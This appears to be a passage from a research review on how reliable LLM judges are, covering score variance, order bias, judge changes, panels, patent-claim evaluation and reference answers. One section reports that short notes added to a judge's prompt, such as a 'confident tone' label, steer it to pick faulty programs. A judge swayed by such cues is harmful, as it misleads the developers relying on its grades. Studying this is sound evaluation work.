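The study whose material is closest to a technical document is *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, scored 20 solutions to a space-mission problem five times each. The reliability of a single score was 0.75 (confidence interval 0.59 to 0.87), and the reliability of the five-run average was 0.94. Averaging therefore raises the highest possible correlation with a perfect expert from about 0.87 to 0.97. Reruns can't show how close the judge comes to that limit.

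### Close rankings in the MÖVE benchmark

Small random variation in a judge's scores matters most when developers rank systems that are nearly equal. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues ranked 39 models on tasks from the German public sector for their benchmark *MÖVE* (June 2026), with GPT-4o mini (2024) as the judge. They set the temperature to zero and fixed the random seed, but the scores still varied, because OpenAI doesn't guarantee identical outputs even with those settings.

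The team had the judge grade 200 outputs per task ten times each. The 95% intervals for the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, were between 0.009 and 0.021 wide, depending on the criterion. The summarisation scores of all 39 models lie between 0.46 and 0.78, so adjacent models in the ranking are only about 0.008 apart on average, and rerunning the judge could swap them. The final scores also include measures that don't use a judge, which somewhat reduces the effect of this variation. Dalerci and colleagues advise reading the ranking as broad tiers.

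This study's subject matter is close to that of technical documents, since its sources include EU legal acts, Swiss court decisions and ministry publications. But the judge graded summaries, answers and topic lists based on those sources, and never had to decide whether a legal text was itself sound.

### Answer order and notes in the prompt

A judge can be stable when nothing changes and still change its verdict for reasons unrelated to quality. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, published in July 2026, therefore divide reliability into four parts:

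- validity, measured as accuracy against human labels;
- robustness to biases such as a preference for the first or the longer answer;
- independence of errors when several verdicts are combined;
- auditability, which means that the logs show how the final verdict came about.

The eight judges tested were four sizes of Qwen3 (2025), from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four releases of MiniMax M2, from M2 to M2.7 (2025 and 2026). On 419 pairs of answers to general instructions, swapping the order of the two answers changed 32% of verdicts for the smallest Qwen3 model and 12% to 15% for the MiniMax models. The more accurate judges were less sensitive to order, but even M2.7 changed its verdict on about one pair in seven.

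Remarks about a text can affect a judge's verdict much more than the text's position. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) tested this in *Bias in the Loop* with 5,352 pairs, each containing a correct and a faulty item. The items were programs, program repairs or unit tests (here, an input and the output a correct program should give). The team added a short note about the two candidates to the prompt, without changing the candidates. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small code model from 2024, picked the correct program.

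| Note about the first program | Correct program first | Correct program second |
|---|---|---|
| none | 61.0% | 44.3% |
| confident, constructive tone | 92.6% | 8.4% |
| refined revision of the other | 86.9% | 16.8% |
| follows an expert handbook | 78.1% | 23.9% |
| extended, highly detailed | 30.4% | 72.1% |

The note about tone made the judge choose the first program almost regardless of the code. If the team had tested only pairs with the correct program first, the note would have seemed to improve the judge greatly.

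A larger judge, which Zhao and colleagues identify only as "GPT", showed the same effect less strongly. It picked the correct unit test 77.5% of the time without a note, and 61.0% of the time with a note that the first candidate had rich formatting and engaging trivia. Two identical runs agreed on 81.6% of the items with that note, up from 69.9% without it, so a developer who checked only repeatability would have preferred the prompt that made the judge worse. For cost reasons, the team tested this judge only with the correct candidate first, so its gains under other notes may only reflect a stronger bias towards the first position.

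Like patent claims, software has parts that have to fit together, and a tiny change can break the whole. Unlike patent claims, code can be run to establish which candidate is correct. The notes are artificial, but real drafts carry similar cues, such as the label "revised after attorney review" on a patent draft.

Rewording the prompt can also change a judge's verdicts. When Yagubyan used an equivalent prompt, the majority verdict changed in a quarter of the cases, though the test covered only ten questions. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) recommends testing for sensitivity to wording before comparing a judge with people, and measuring it separately from the judge's general noise, because a better prompt can fix only the sensitivity to wording.

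### Changing the judge model

Providers replace their models every few months, so an evaluation that runs for a year will probably use more than one judge. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 judges each scored 977 Brazilian exam essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) to Sonnet 4.6 (2026) lowered the average score for the same essays by 133 points. A school that switched versions between two years would therefore have recorded a large drop in scores even if its students wrote equally well. Student essays have an official five-part rubric but little specialist content.

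A newer or larger judge isn't necessarily better on technical material. One of the four datasets Yang, Hou and Yang used contains 200 examples from technical support questions, which people had labelled on a three-level scale. The smallest Qwen3 model matched the human label on 59.5% of them and the largest on 53.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the general instructions, the same increase in size raised accuracy from 46.3% to 67.8%. The best judge on the support questions was GLM-5.1 (2026), which was not one of the eight main models, with 68.0%. These examples have specialist content but lack the prescribed parts and required links of a patent claim or a safety case, and the researchers did not measure order effects on them.

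Different judges may also apply the same criterion differently. In MÖVE, which used three judges from different providers, scores for the same output varied two to four times as much between judges as between one judge's repeated runs. When asked whether an answer was faithful to its source, GPT-4o mini rejected answers unless the source stated the causal link explicitly, while Llama 3.3 70B (2024) accepted reasonable inferences. A lawyer might defend either reading, and rerunning both judges would not resolve the disagreement.

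### What averaging repairs

The average error of a repeated score has two parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance / n

Bias is the distance between the judge's long-run average and the correct score, variance measures the scatter between runs, and n is the number of runs. Suppose the phone claim with the swapped components deserves 2 out of 5. The judge fails to detect the swap, so its scores average 4, with a standard deviation of 0.8. Averaging 16 runs reduces the standard deviation of the average to 0.8 / √16 = 0.2, but the bias is still 2 points.

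In the essay study, reruns of the same judge accounted for 7.8% of the total variation in scores. Differences between judges accounted for 32%, partly because some judges are stricter and partly because they react differently to particular essays. Averaging one judge's reruns reduces only the 7.8%, so, as Sunkavalli points out, it makes the score more precise without removing the judge's bias.

Majority votes have a further drawback when the aim is to catch faults. If a judge detects a fault in 40% of runs, a majority of five runs will report it only 32% of the time, because voting reinforces the judge's most common verdict. Flagging the document if any of the five runs reports a fault would catch it 92% of the time, if the runs were independent. This rule also produces more false alarms: a sound document that the judge wrongly flags in 5% of single runs would be flagged 23% of the time.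 The extra false alarms may be acceptable when the document is a safety argument.

### Panels of judges

If one judge's bias survives averaging, a panel of different models might cancel it out. This works only if their errors are independent. When each pair of judges has an error correlation of ρ, a panel of k judges contains about as much information as this number of independent ones:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

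Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. On a second dataset, the panel was right on 77.7% of the items and its best member on 84.2%.

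Repeated votes from one model are even more alike. Yang, Hou and Yang found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes of the Qwen3 models on the general instructions, and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax. Taking five votes instead of one raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. Panels of different models also gained less than they would have if their errors had been independent. Letting a weak judge debate a strong one produced much larger improvements, of up to 32 points, but these cannot be audited. The software recorded a vote for the first answer whenever it could not read a first-round verdict, and it kept no log of how often that happened. Some of the improvement may therefore come from repairing unreadable verdicts.

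Better models still tend to make errors on the same items. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) combined the verdicts of three 2026 models, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on 400 pairs of chat answers. Each model alone was right 91% to 93% of the time, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

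Adding weaker judges can help, because they make different mistakes. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six strong ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. On the chat answers, this mixed panel was slightly less accurate than the three strongest models (91.5% against 93.3%). It was more accurate than those three (71.3% against 68.0%) on 300 pairs about the safety of answers, where the strong models had little advantage.

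None of these panels graded technical documents, so it is unclear which of the two cases a panel for patent claims would resemble. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking the judges against a small set of items with trusted labels to see how accurate each judge is and which mistakes they share. For patent claims, those labels would have to come from patent experts.

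## Criteria for news summaries compared with criteria for patent claims

The second premise of the transfer argument is that a judge can apply the criteria for a good technical document. Patents offer the most direct test. G-Eval became known for evaluating news summaries. Jiang and colleagues gave it criteria for patent claims and compared its judgements with those of patent experts.

### What a claim set contains

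A patent contains a numbered list of claims. An independent claim stands alone and covers the core of the invention. A dependent claim refers to an earlier claim, includes everything in it and adds a restriction. *PatentEval* (Zuo, Gerdes and colleagues, 2024), a study of errors in machine-written patents, gives the example of a lighted pencil. Claim 1 covers a pencil shaft with a light attached, and claim 2 covers the same pencil with a removable light.

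Small words in a patent claim have legal effects. A device "comprising" three parts may have others, but a device "consisting of" three parts may not. A claim first mentions a part with "a" ("a processor") and afterwards uses "the" ("the processor"). Without the earlier mention, which patent lawyers call the antecedent basis, the reader can't tell which part the claim means. Zuo and colleagues list 19 kinds of claim error, including dependent claims that fail to narrow the claim they refer to and "wishful" claims that state a goal without a way of reaching it.

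### Two sets of criteria

Jiang and colleagues asked experts to rate claim sets on four criteria and combined the ratings into a fifth criterion, overall quality. Each of the four roughly corresponds to one of SummEval's criteria for news summaries.

| News criterion | Closest patent criterion | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance: the summary has the important content and leaves out the rest | Feature completeness: the claims cover all critical aspects of the invention | A summary without a minor detail is just shorter, but a claim without one feature covers a different set of devices |
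| Fluency: the sentences are grammatical | Conceptual clarity: the wording is clear and unambiguous | "A large memory" is fluent, but nobody can tell how large |
| Consistency: every statement follows from the article | Terminology consistency: each part keeps its name throughout | A news writer may vary words freely, but a claim that changes "processor" to "chip" may seem to add a second part |
| Coherence: the sentences form an organised whole | Logical linkage: the features have the right connections to each other | A well-organised claim can still connect the wrong parts |

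The shared word "consistency" is misleading because it means agreement with the source text for news summaries and consistent vocabulary for patent claims. A judge that checked the phone claim against the inventor's description for news-style consistency could in principle notice the swapped processor, but the swap would count as one unsupported statement among several true ones.

The patent criteria have a similar weakness, which lies in the formula for overall quality:

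overall = (4 × completeness + 2 × clarity + 2 × consistency + 3 × linkage) / 11

The scale runs from 0 to 10. If an expert gives the swapped phone claim 10 for completeness, clarity and terminology, and 0 for linkage, the overall score is 80 / 11 ≈ 7.3. The rating guide describes this score as high quality with minor issues, even though the claim would fail to protect the phone the inventor designed.

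The criteria also leave out novelty and non-obviousness, the two requirements that a patent examiner has to search earlier inventions to assess. Jiang and colleagues point out that real examiners don't have a reference answer to compare with either.

### GPT-4 with the patent criteria

Their dataset, Patent-CE, contains 1,228 comparisons. Each consists of a reference claim set, two machine-written sets for the same invention, and a label for each criterion showing whether the experts rated one set higher or both equally. The material comes from two earlier studies, one using US patents and one using European ones, with additional ratings by patent attorneys. The labels are balanced. For overall quality, the experts rated the two sets equally in 31% of cases and favoured each set almost equally often in the rest. Jiang and colleagues held out 184 comparisons for testing.

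The judge was GPT-4, a 2023 model. Its prompt contained the reference claims, one draft, definitions of the four criteria and a description of each score band. The researchers instructed the model to treat the reference as scoring 100 on every criterion and to return four scores. They computed overall quality with the same formula they used for the experts' scores.

The table gives Kendall correlations between each method's preferences and the experts'. BLEU-1 measures the share of a draft's words that also occur in the reference, with a penalty for drafts that are too short. BERTScore compares words by their meaning, as represented by a language model, instead of their spelling. The UniEval figures are for relevance to the reference. PatClaimEval is the researchers' own evaluator.

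| Method | Completeness | Clarity | Consistency | Linkage | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.305 | 0.359 | 0.284 | 0.335 | 0.326 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.282 | 0.280 | 0.261 | 0.346 | 0.303 |
| BERTScore | 0.241 | 0.251 | 0.242 | 0.272 | 0.239 |
| UniEval | 0.339 | 0.337 | 0.261 | 0.301 | 0.337 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | 0.377 | 0.412 | 0.276 | 0.350 | 0.277 |
| PatClaimEval | 0.400 | 0.461 | 0.354 | 0.419 | 0.477 |

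GPT-4 was the best of the existing methods on completeness and clarity. On linkage it was level with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words appear in the same order in both texts. On overall quality it fell behind five older metrics, including BLEU-1. The gap between 0.277 and 0.326 is small enough to be chance with a test set of this size, so the table doesn't prove that counting matching words is better than asking GPT-4. But even with the right criteria and a model answer, GPT-4 had no clear advantage over counting matching words on overall quality.

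The overall correlation may understate the judge's performance. It is lower than three of the four correlations for the scores that go into it, although averaging several noisy scores normally gives a better one. One possible cause is that a weighted total of four scores is rarely exactly equal for two drafts, so the judge would have missed most of the ties. The classification results fit this explanation, because the F1 score falls when a method never predicts one of the classes. GPT-4's F1 score equals its accuracy on completeness (both 54.8%) but is lower than its accuracy on overall quality (46.9% compared with 49.6%).

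The accuracy of every method except GPT-4 corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 184. GPT-4's five accuracy figures don't fit a test set of that size, but they all fit one of 135, so Jiang and colleagues may have scored GPT-4 on fewer comparisons than the other methods.

G-Eval with GPT-4 had Spearman correlations between 0.310 and 0.481 on patent claims, compared with 0.455 to 0.582 on the news summaries in SummEval. The two ranges aren't strictly comparable, because the news figures come from five-point ratings and the patent figures from three-way preferences. Jiang and colleagues also don't report how often two patent experts agreed on the same comparison, so it is unclear whether a correlation of 0.35 on linkage means that the judge is poor at assessing it or that the labels are noisy.

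Jiang and colleagues' worked example suggests that the linkage labels may partly measure wording rather than whether parts are connected correctly. It compares two drafts for a shroud, a fitting that snaps onto a medical container. The better draft has "an annular edge" where the other has "a annular edge", which they count as clearer language. In claim 3, the better draft also introduces a feature of the spike with "wherein", where the other draft omits the word, and they count this as stronger logical linkage. Both drafts describe the same parts with the same connections, and the example contains no error like a processor wired to the wrong component.

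### Why word overlap did well

Word-overlap metrics wrongly penalise rewording in news summaries, but Jiang and colleagues argue that patent claims are different. The reference uses exact terms that meet examination standards, and the draft describes the same invention, so different wording is often less precise. Metrics that compare meanings treat near-synonyms as equivalent, so their scores don't reflect the lost precision. This would explain why BERTScore did worse than BLEU-1 on all five criteria, the reverse of the usual result on ordinary text.

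The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't mean that overlap detects faulty connections. If the original phone claim is the reference, 23 of the 24 words in the swapped version match it. A correct draft that says "holds" instead of "stores" and "coupled with" instead of "connected to" matches on only 22 of its 25 words. BLEU-1 would score the faulty claim higher, even after the penalty for being one word shorter. *Adaptive Cost-Efficient Evaluation for Reliable Patent Claim Generation* (2026) makes the more general point that a draft can be very close to the reference in meaning and still have a fatal legal flaw, such as a missing antecedent.

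BLEU-1 did quite well on Patent-CE. Its three-way accuracy on overall quality was 52.2%, even though it almost never gives two drafts the same score and so gets nearly every tie wrong. If the test set has the same share of ties as the whole dataset, BLEU-1 agreed with the experts on roughly three quarters of the pairs where they had a preference. Most of those preferences must therefore correspond to differences in wording that a word count can detect, so a high score on this dataset would be weak evidence that a judge can follow how the parts of a device fit together.

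### An evaluator trained on expert comparisons

PatClaimEval is a set of five small models, one for each criterion. Jiang and colleagues started from Longformer, a 2020 language model that can process long texts, and trained it on the comparisons outside the test set. Each model takes the reference and one draft as input and returns a score between 0 and 1.

For drafts B and C with scores s_B and s_C, the training penalty depends on the experts' label:

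- If they preferred B, the penalty is max(0, m − (s_B − s_C)).
- If they preferred C, it is max(0, m − (s_C − s_B)).
- If they rated the drafts equally, it is max(0, |s_B − s_C| − n).

The margin m is the minimum amount by which the better draft should outscore the other, and the tolerance n is the largest score difference allowed between equally good drafts. Suppose m is 0.3, n is 0.05 and the model scores B at 0.7 and C at 0.6. If the experts preferred B, the order is right, but the difference of 0.1 is smaller than m, so the penalty is 0.2. If they preferred C, the penalty is 0.4. If they judged the drafts equal, it is 0.05. Training adjusts the model to reduce these penalties, so it learns which draft is better without being given absolute grades.

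PatClaimEval had a Kendall correlation of 0.477 on overall quality, well ahead of the next best method, UniEval, at 0.337. Its advantage nearly disappeared when the task was to name the better draft or declare a tie. PatClaimEval's accuracy was 56.5%, compared with 52.7% for UniEval and about 35% for always giving the same answer. With 184 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for PatClaimEval's accuracy runs from about 49% to 64%. On linkage, its accuracy was 52.7%, slightly lower than that of GPT-4 or ROUGE-L.

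The test also favoured a trained model. Jiang and colleagues chose the 184 comparisons at random, so the training and test sets have the same sources, and different drafts for one patent could appear in both. PatClaimEval may have learned how these experts mark and what these systems get wrong. That is useful for ranking similar drafts, but the results might differ for claims from another system or patent office.

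### A much higher correlation on first claims

In a later study, *PatentScore*, Yoo, Xu and Cao (2025) report far better results. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, write and then grade the first claims of 400 patents. The model's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.819 with the average rating of three experts.

The judge graded each claim from 1 to 5 on six criteria, with a separate prompt for each:

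- structure: the claim has an introduction, a linking phrase such as "comprising" and a list of elements;
- punctuation: the colon, semicolons, final "and" and full stop are in the right places;
- antecedent basis: every "the" refers back to an "a" or "an";
- element referencing: each part keeps the same name;
- validity and uniqueness: each part adds a distinctive technical feature;
- scope: the wording sets clear limits.

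The team ran every prompt ten times and averaged the scores. A seventh score, BERTScore, measured similarity to the original claim.

Yoo and colleagues derived the weights by removing one score at a time and measuring how much the correlation fell and the average error grew. Each score's weight is its share of the total performance loss. The six judge scores received weights between 0.159 and 0.173, and BERTScore received 0.001. The weighting made almost no difference, since equal weights had already given a correlation of 0.818. The team derived the weights from the same 400 claims it used for the test, but this hardly matters because the weighting had so little effect.

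The removal results are odd, however. Removing any one of the six judge scores reduced the correlation by 9% to 12%. If the six scores were equally informative and unrelated to each other, removing one would reduce the correlation by about 9%. The reduction should be smaller if the scores overlap, and a judge's marks for structure, punctuation and antecedents probably overlap a good deal.

The experts agreed well with each other, with correlations between 0.795 and 0.847. The team compared the judge with the average of the three experts, which is an easier comparison, so the judge's similar correlation doesn't show that it matched them. Another expert of the same quality would correlate with that average at about 0.87, and the judge was a little below this, which is still a strong result for such a small model.

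It is less clear what the evaluation did well. The prompts give the judge only the claim, without the description of the invention. The judge could detect that a claim calls the same part both a screen and a display, but it could not check whether the processor should connect to the memory. The swapped phone claim has the same structure, punctuation and terms as the original, so it should get the same six scores. Only BERTScore uses the original claim, and its weight is practically zero.

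Two of the criteria can also favour bad claims, even though the rubric uses the vocabulary of patent law. The scope prompt reserves its highest score for claims with exact specifications, such as an 8-core processor running at 2.4 GHz, but a competitor could avoid infringing that claim by using a different processor. The uniqueness prompt gives the lowest score to a device made of a processor and a memory because the parts are generic, although an invention can consist of a new arrangement of ordinary parts.

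The panel consisted of one legal expert and two technical experts, whom Yoo and colleagues described as PhD candidates in an earlier version of the paper. The claims covered two broad fields, human necessities and physics, and a single model both wrote and judged them. A robustness check with Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash gave correlations of 0.745 and 0.731, but the two versions of the paper describe it differently. In the earlier version these models judged the claims, while in the published version they wrote them.

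BLEU and ROUGE-L had slightly negative correlations with the experts' judgments in the PatentScore study (−0.117 and −0.159), but were among the better metrics on Patent-CE. This is probably because Patent-CE compares two drafts for the same invention, while PatentScore compares claims for 400 different inventions. Across different inventions, overlap with the original claim depends on the invention and how many ways it can be described, as well as on the quality of the draft.

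Methods other than LLM judges can therefore also assess the formal side of claim quality. In the study by Zuo and colleagues, a simple rule-based checker was the best metric for machine-written claims, with a Kendall correlation of 0.412. In *Pointer-Augmented Autoregressive Generation of Patent Claims with Joint Topology and Content Decoding* (2026), automatic structure checks ranked four systems in the same order as two patent practitioners did.

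### Full drafts and examination letters

Two benchmarks from 2026 used newer judges on longer patent documents. In *Benchmarking Patent Drafting from Inventor-Style Disclosures* (Jiang, Sun and Goetz, August 2026), models write a full application from an informal description of an invention. The judge, DeepSeek-V3 (released in December 2024), scored each draft against the granted patent. A licensed patent attorney and a trainee compared pairs of drafts for 60 inventions. The table shows how often the judge preferred the same draft as the experts, and how well the two experts agreed with each other.

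| Criterion | Judge's agreement with experts | Kappa between the two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 82% | 0.79 |
| Consistency between claims and description | 76% | 0.73 |
| Clarity | 68% | 0.71 |
| Legality | 62% | 0.65 |

Jiang, Sun and Goetz call this substantial agreement on all four criteria. That is generous for legality, where the judge and the experts differed on more than a third of the comparisons. The judge did best on whether the content is there and worst on whether the draft follows the conventions of patent law, much as GPT-4 had done better on completeness than on terminology. But the experts' agreement with each other falls in the same order, so part of the decline must come from legality being harder for anyone to judge. The size of that part can't be determined, because percentages and kappas are on different scales. If each percentage rests on 60 comparisons,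 the 62% for legality has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. The figure for consistency is hard to interpret, because neither published judge prompt includes a separate score for whether the claims match the description.

*PatRe* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) studies patent examination rather than drafting. Models wrote both office actions, in which an examiner accepts or rejects claims and gives reasons, and applicants' replies. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small 2026 model, graded both from 1 to 10 on soundness, clarity, constructiveness, completeness and language style. Three PhD students in intellectual property graded a sample of 200 documents on the same criteria.

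The judge's Pearson correlation with the students was 0.681, close to the students' 0.729 with each other. The gap was wider on Kendall's tau, at 0.448 against 0.586. A much cruder measure, which only checked whether a letter reached the same decision as the real examiner, did just as well on tau (0.449), but its Pearson correlation was only 0.486.

The judge's absolute scores were less reliable than these correlations suggest. For the applicants' replies, it gave DeepSeek-V3.2 an average of 8.37 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 8.34, while the students gave them 5.05 and 6.67. The students read only a sample, but they put Gemini 1.6 points ahead, whereas the judge scored the two systems almost equally. Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence so far that a recent judge can approach trained readers on patent documents. But these documents are arguments, and the criteria would suit almost any professional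 text and don't require the judge to decide whether a claim connects the right parts.

### Three explanations for the gap

LLM judges do worse on some patent criteria than their reputation from news and chat would suggest. This could be because they had the wrong criteria, because the models were old, or because the models had too little training on patents.

Wrong criteria can't be the whole explanation. Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the patent criteria with score bands and a model answer, and it still did no better than word overlap on linkage and overall quality. How much the patent criteria helped is unknown, because they didn't run GPT-4 with the news criteria on the same claims. UniEval, which they used to score only relevance, came closer to the experts on overall quality than GPT-4 did with all four patent criteria. Patent criteria could also be wrong if their written definitions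 don't capture what experts value, which is probably true of PatentScore's emphasis on exact specifications.

Of the possible explanations, the age of the judge has the least evidence for or against it. Patent-CE tested one general-purpose judge, which is now more than three years old. Later studies used different models, but they also used different documents, criteria and experts, so a higher or lower figure can't be attributed to the model. *When Reasoning Hurts Legal Drafting* (July 2026) comes closer to testing this because it uses Claude Opus 4.6 to grade claims alongside patent attorneys. However, only one expert rated each example, so there is no measure of agreement between experts to compare the judge with. The study also cites Patent-CE as evidence that judges align well with people on patent claims, which is true of completeness and clarity but not of overall quality.

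The drafting benchmark gives a rough limit on how much a newer judge could improve agreement with experts. Jiang, Sun and Goetz repeated their evaluation with GLM-5.2, a 2026 model, which had the same preference as DeepSeek-V3 on about 82% of claim comparisons. They didn't compare GLM-5.2 with the attorney. If the 82% also holds for legality on the experts' 60 cases, GLM-5.2 could agree with the experts at most 80% of the time, and only if it agreed with them in every case where it differed from DeepSeek-V3. Agreement also still varies by criterion with newer judges. In *Vibe Patenting* (2026), a judge's scores had a correlation of 0.717 with an attorney's overall but only 0.103 on claim strength.

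Jiang and colleagues favour the third explanation, suggesting that GPT-4 was weak on terminology and overall quality because it had not trained extensively on patent texts. PatClaimEval's better correlations don't clearly support this, because it learned from about a thousand expert comparisons, not from a large collection of patents. It was built on Longformer, a general model that the researchers chose because the available patent models were closed or couldn't read enough text. The result shows that the experts' preferences follow patterns that a small model can learn and that GPT-4's scores did not capture. Those patterns may reflect patent law, or how these experts use the scale and when they call a tie. Worked examples had a similar effect on SummEval, where four were enough to bring two judges into line with the experts, even though judging news summaries requires no patent training.

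The data show that the right list of criteria is not sufficient, but they don't show whether the poor results come from the model's age or its lack of training on the task. Researchers could test this at little cost by running both GPT-4 and a current model on the 184 test comparisons, using the news criteria and then the patent criteria, with and without a few labelled examples from the training set. A second expert would also need to label the same comparisons, because even a perfect judge might get a mediocre score against one expert's labels.

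## How much domain knowledge a judge needs

The third premise of the transfer argument is that the judge knows the field well enough to apply the criteria. The case against it runs as follows:

1. To tell whether a specialist statement is correct, a grader has to know the correct answer or be able to work it out.
2. On many specialist questions, language models give wrong answers.
3. A judge that would have given a wrong answer itself is likely to accept that answer from another model.

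Therefore, a judge is least reliable on the questions where developers most need a grader.

A judge can need less domain knowledge than the writer when checking an answer is easier than producing it. For example, finding two whole numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes a while, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 works. Few technical documents have such a quick test, so in practice the judge needs a reference or a source to check against. Given the inventor's description, a grader who knows little about phones can still see that the processor should connect to the memory, because the person who wrote the description supplied that knowledge.

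### Judges with and without a correct answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested both the argument and the reply in *No Free Labels*. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full answers, and the team added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. One question is how a two-year lease of telephones affects a company's accounts. A grader has to know that the accounting standard allows a simplified treatment for low-value items, and then follow three short calculations.

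Six models answered all 200 questions. Three people marked each answer, counting it as incorrect if any step was wrong. The team dropped the 14% of answers on which the markers reached no clear verdict.

Five of the six models, all from 2024, then served as judges. Each judge had also answered the questions, so the researchers could separate those it got right from those it got wrong. The table shows each judge's agreement with the human markers, measured by Cohen's kappa, when it had to pick the correct answer from a pair. Yi 1.5 34B is left out because it followed the same pattern with lower kappa.

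| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Own answer as reference | Expert's answer as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
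| Qwen 2.5 7B | wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

If ties are ignored, a kappa of 0.30 means that GPT-4o picked the correct answer about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With the expert's answer in the prompt, this rises to about 92%. So a judge needs domain knowledge of its own unless it is given a good reference answer.

Missing knowledge explains the gap better than grading difficulty does. If the questions a model fails were simply harder to grade, a reference should not have closed most of the gap.

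A judge's own answer is no substitute for a reference answer. On questions GPT-4o had answered incorrectly, its kappa fell from 0.30 to 0.16 when it used its own answer as the reference, although the margins of error overlap. The judges were also more likely to pass an incorrect answer if they had written it.

The results were worse when the judge graded one answer at a time, which is closer to how people review a technical document. Without a reference, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.16 on the questions it had failed and only 0.46 on those it had answered correctly. Knowing the answer is therefore not enough to grade reliably, because the judge still has to find the one wrong step in an otherwise sound solution. Giving the judge the expert's answer raised kappa to 0.81 on the questions it had failed and 0.59 on the others.

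These figures probably overstate slightly how much the references help. The human markers saw the same expert answers, so some of the agreement comes from everyone comparing with the same text.

### When a reference helps

A reference has to be correct, and references written by models often aren't. Krumdick and colleagues checked the GPT-4 answers that MT-Bench supplies as references for its 40 maths and reasoning questions, and found 15 of them wrong or inconsistent. They also gave judges deliberately wrong references for questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. The average kappa was 0.21 with a wrong reference, 0.46 with none and 0.69 with an expert's. It was 0.61 when the references were GPT-4o's own answers, confirmed by experts. Experts may therefore be able to check references instead of writing them, which could save time because each finance question and answer took about an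 hour to create and verify.

Good reference materials can also substitute for expertise in human judges. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two researchers graded answers to questions about statutes using the official answers and the relevant law. Their agreement with each other reached a kappa of 0.88, which the study attributes to the materials making legal training unnecessary. An LLM judge agreed with the human verdicts on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. Most of its errors came from being too strict. It rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted, often because they were correct but vague, and accepted 3% of those that people rejected.

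A judge's ability still matters when it has a reference answer. *Climate Finance Bench* (2025) gave two judges the correct answers to questions about climate finance and compared their grades with a person's on 330 answers. On a strict count, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) matched the person 69% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B (2024) 54%. On a looser count that did not separate correct answers from incomplete ones, both scored 84%. The stronger model was therefore better at noticing missing information, a common fault in technical documents. References tend to help weak judges most. Across 11 open models in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), the gains were largest for judges that performed poorly without a reference, though Qwen 2.5 72B (2024) still improved from 79.4% to 84.6%.

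A judge may also disregard a correct reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference answers to factual questions with different ones and told 13 judges to grade only by the reference provided. Each judge saw one answer that matched the reference and one that didn't, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. On science questions with a random replacement, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, mainly because it rejected answers that matched the new reference but contradicted what it had learned in training.

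The replacement reference answers were false, and often absurd, so it was in a sense reasonable for a judge to disregard them. Krumdick and colleagues saw a judge grade an answer correctly despite a faulty reference. But disregarding the reference does harm when it contains a newly revised safety standard, or a patent that defines a common word in an unusual way.

In tests by Lee and colleagues, GPT-5 (2025) never lost more than 2.8 percentage points, and a version of Qwen3-30B (2025) that reasons before answering lost at most 13.8 points, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version. These results are more encouraging than their conclusion that more capable models don't solve this problem.

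### Dietitians, psychologists and GPT-4

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) examined how a judge performs on advice to patients, which has no single correct answer to use as a reference. The researchers wrote 25 requests for dietary advice and 25 about mental health, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo answer each one. Ten registered dietitians, averaging 10 years of experience, and ten clinical psychologists, averaging 15, chose the better answer in their own field. They also answered two narrower questions about each pair, such as which answer was more accurate, and explained their choices.

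GPT-4, a 2023 model, did the same task with and without an expert persona (an instruction to act as a dietitian or psychologist). The table shows how often it agreed with the experts.

| Question | Dietetics | Dietetics, with persona | Mental health | Mental health, with persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better overall | 64% | 68% | 60% | 64% |
| Accuracy | 56% | 67% | 80% | 80% |
| Clarity | 55% | 60% | 70% | 40% |
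| Professional standards | 80% | 80% | 64% | 73% |
| Educational context | 55% | 45% | 60% | 70% |
| Personalisation | 56% | 44% | 67% | 67% |

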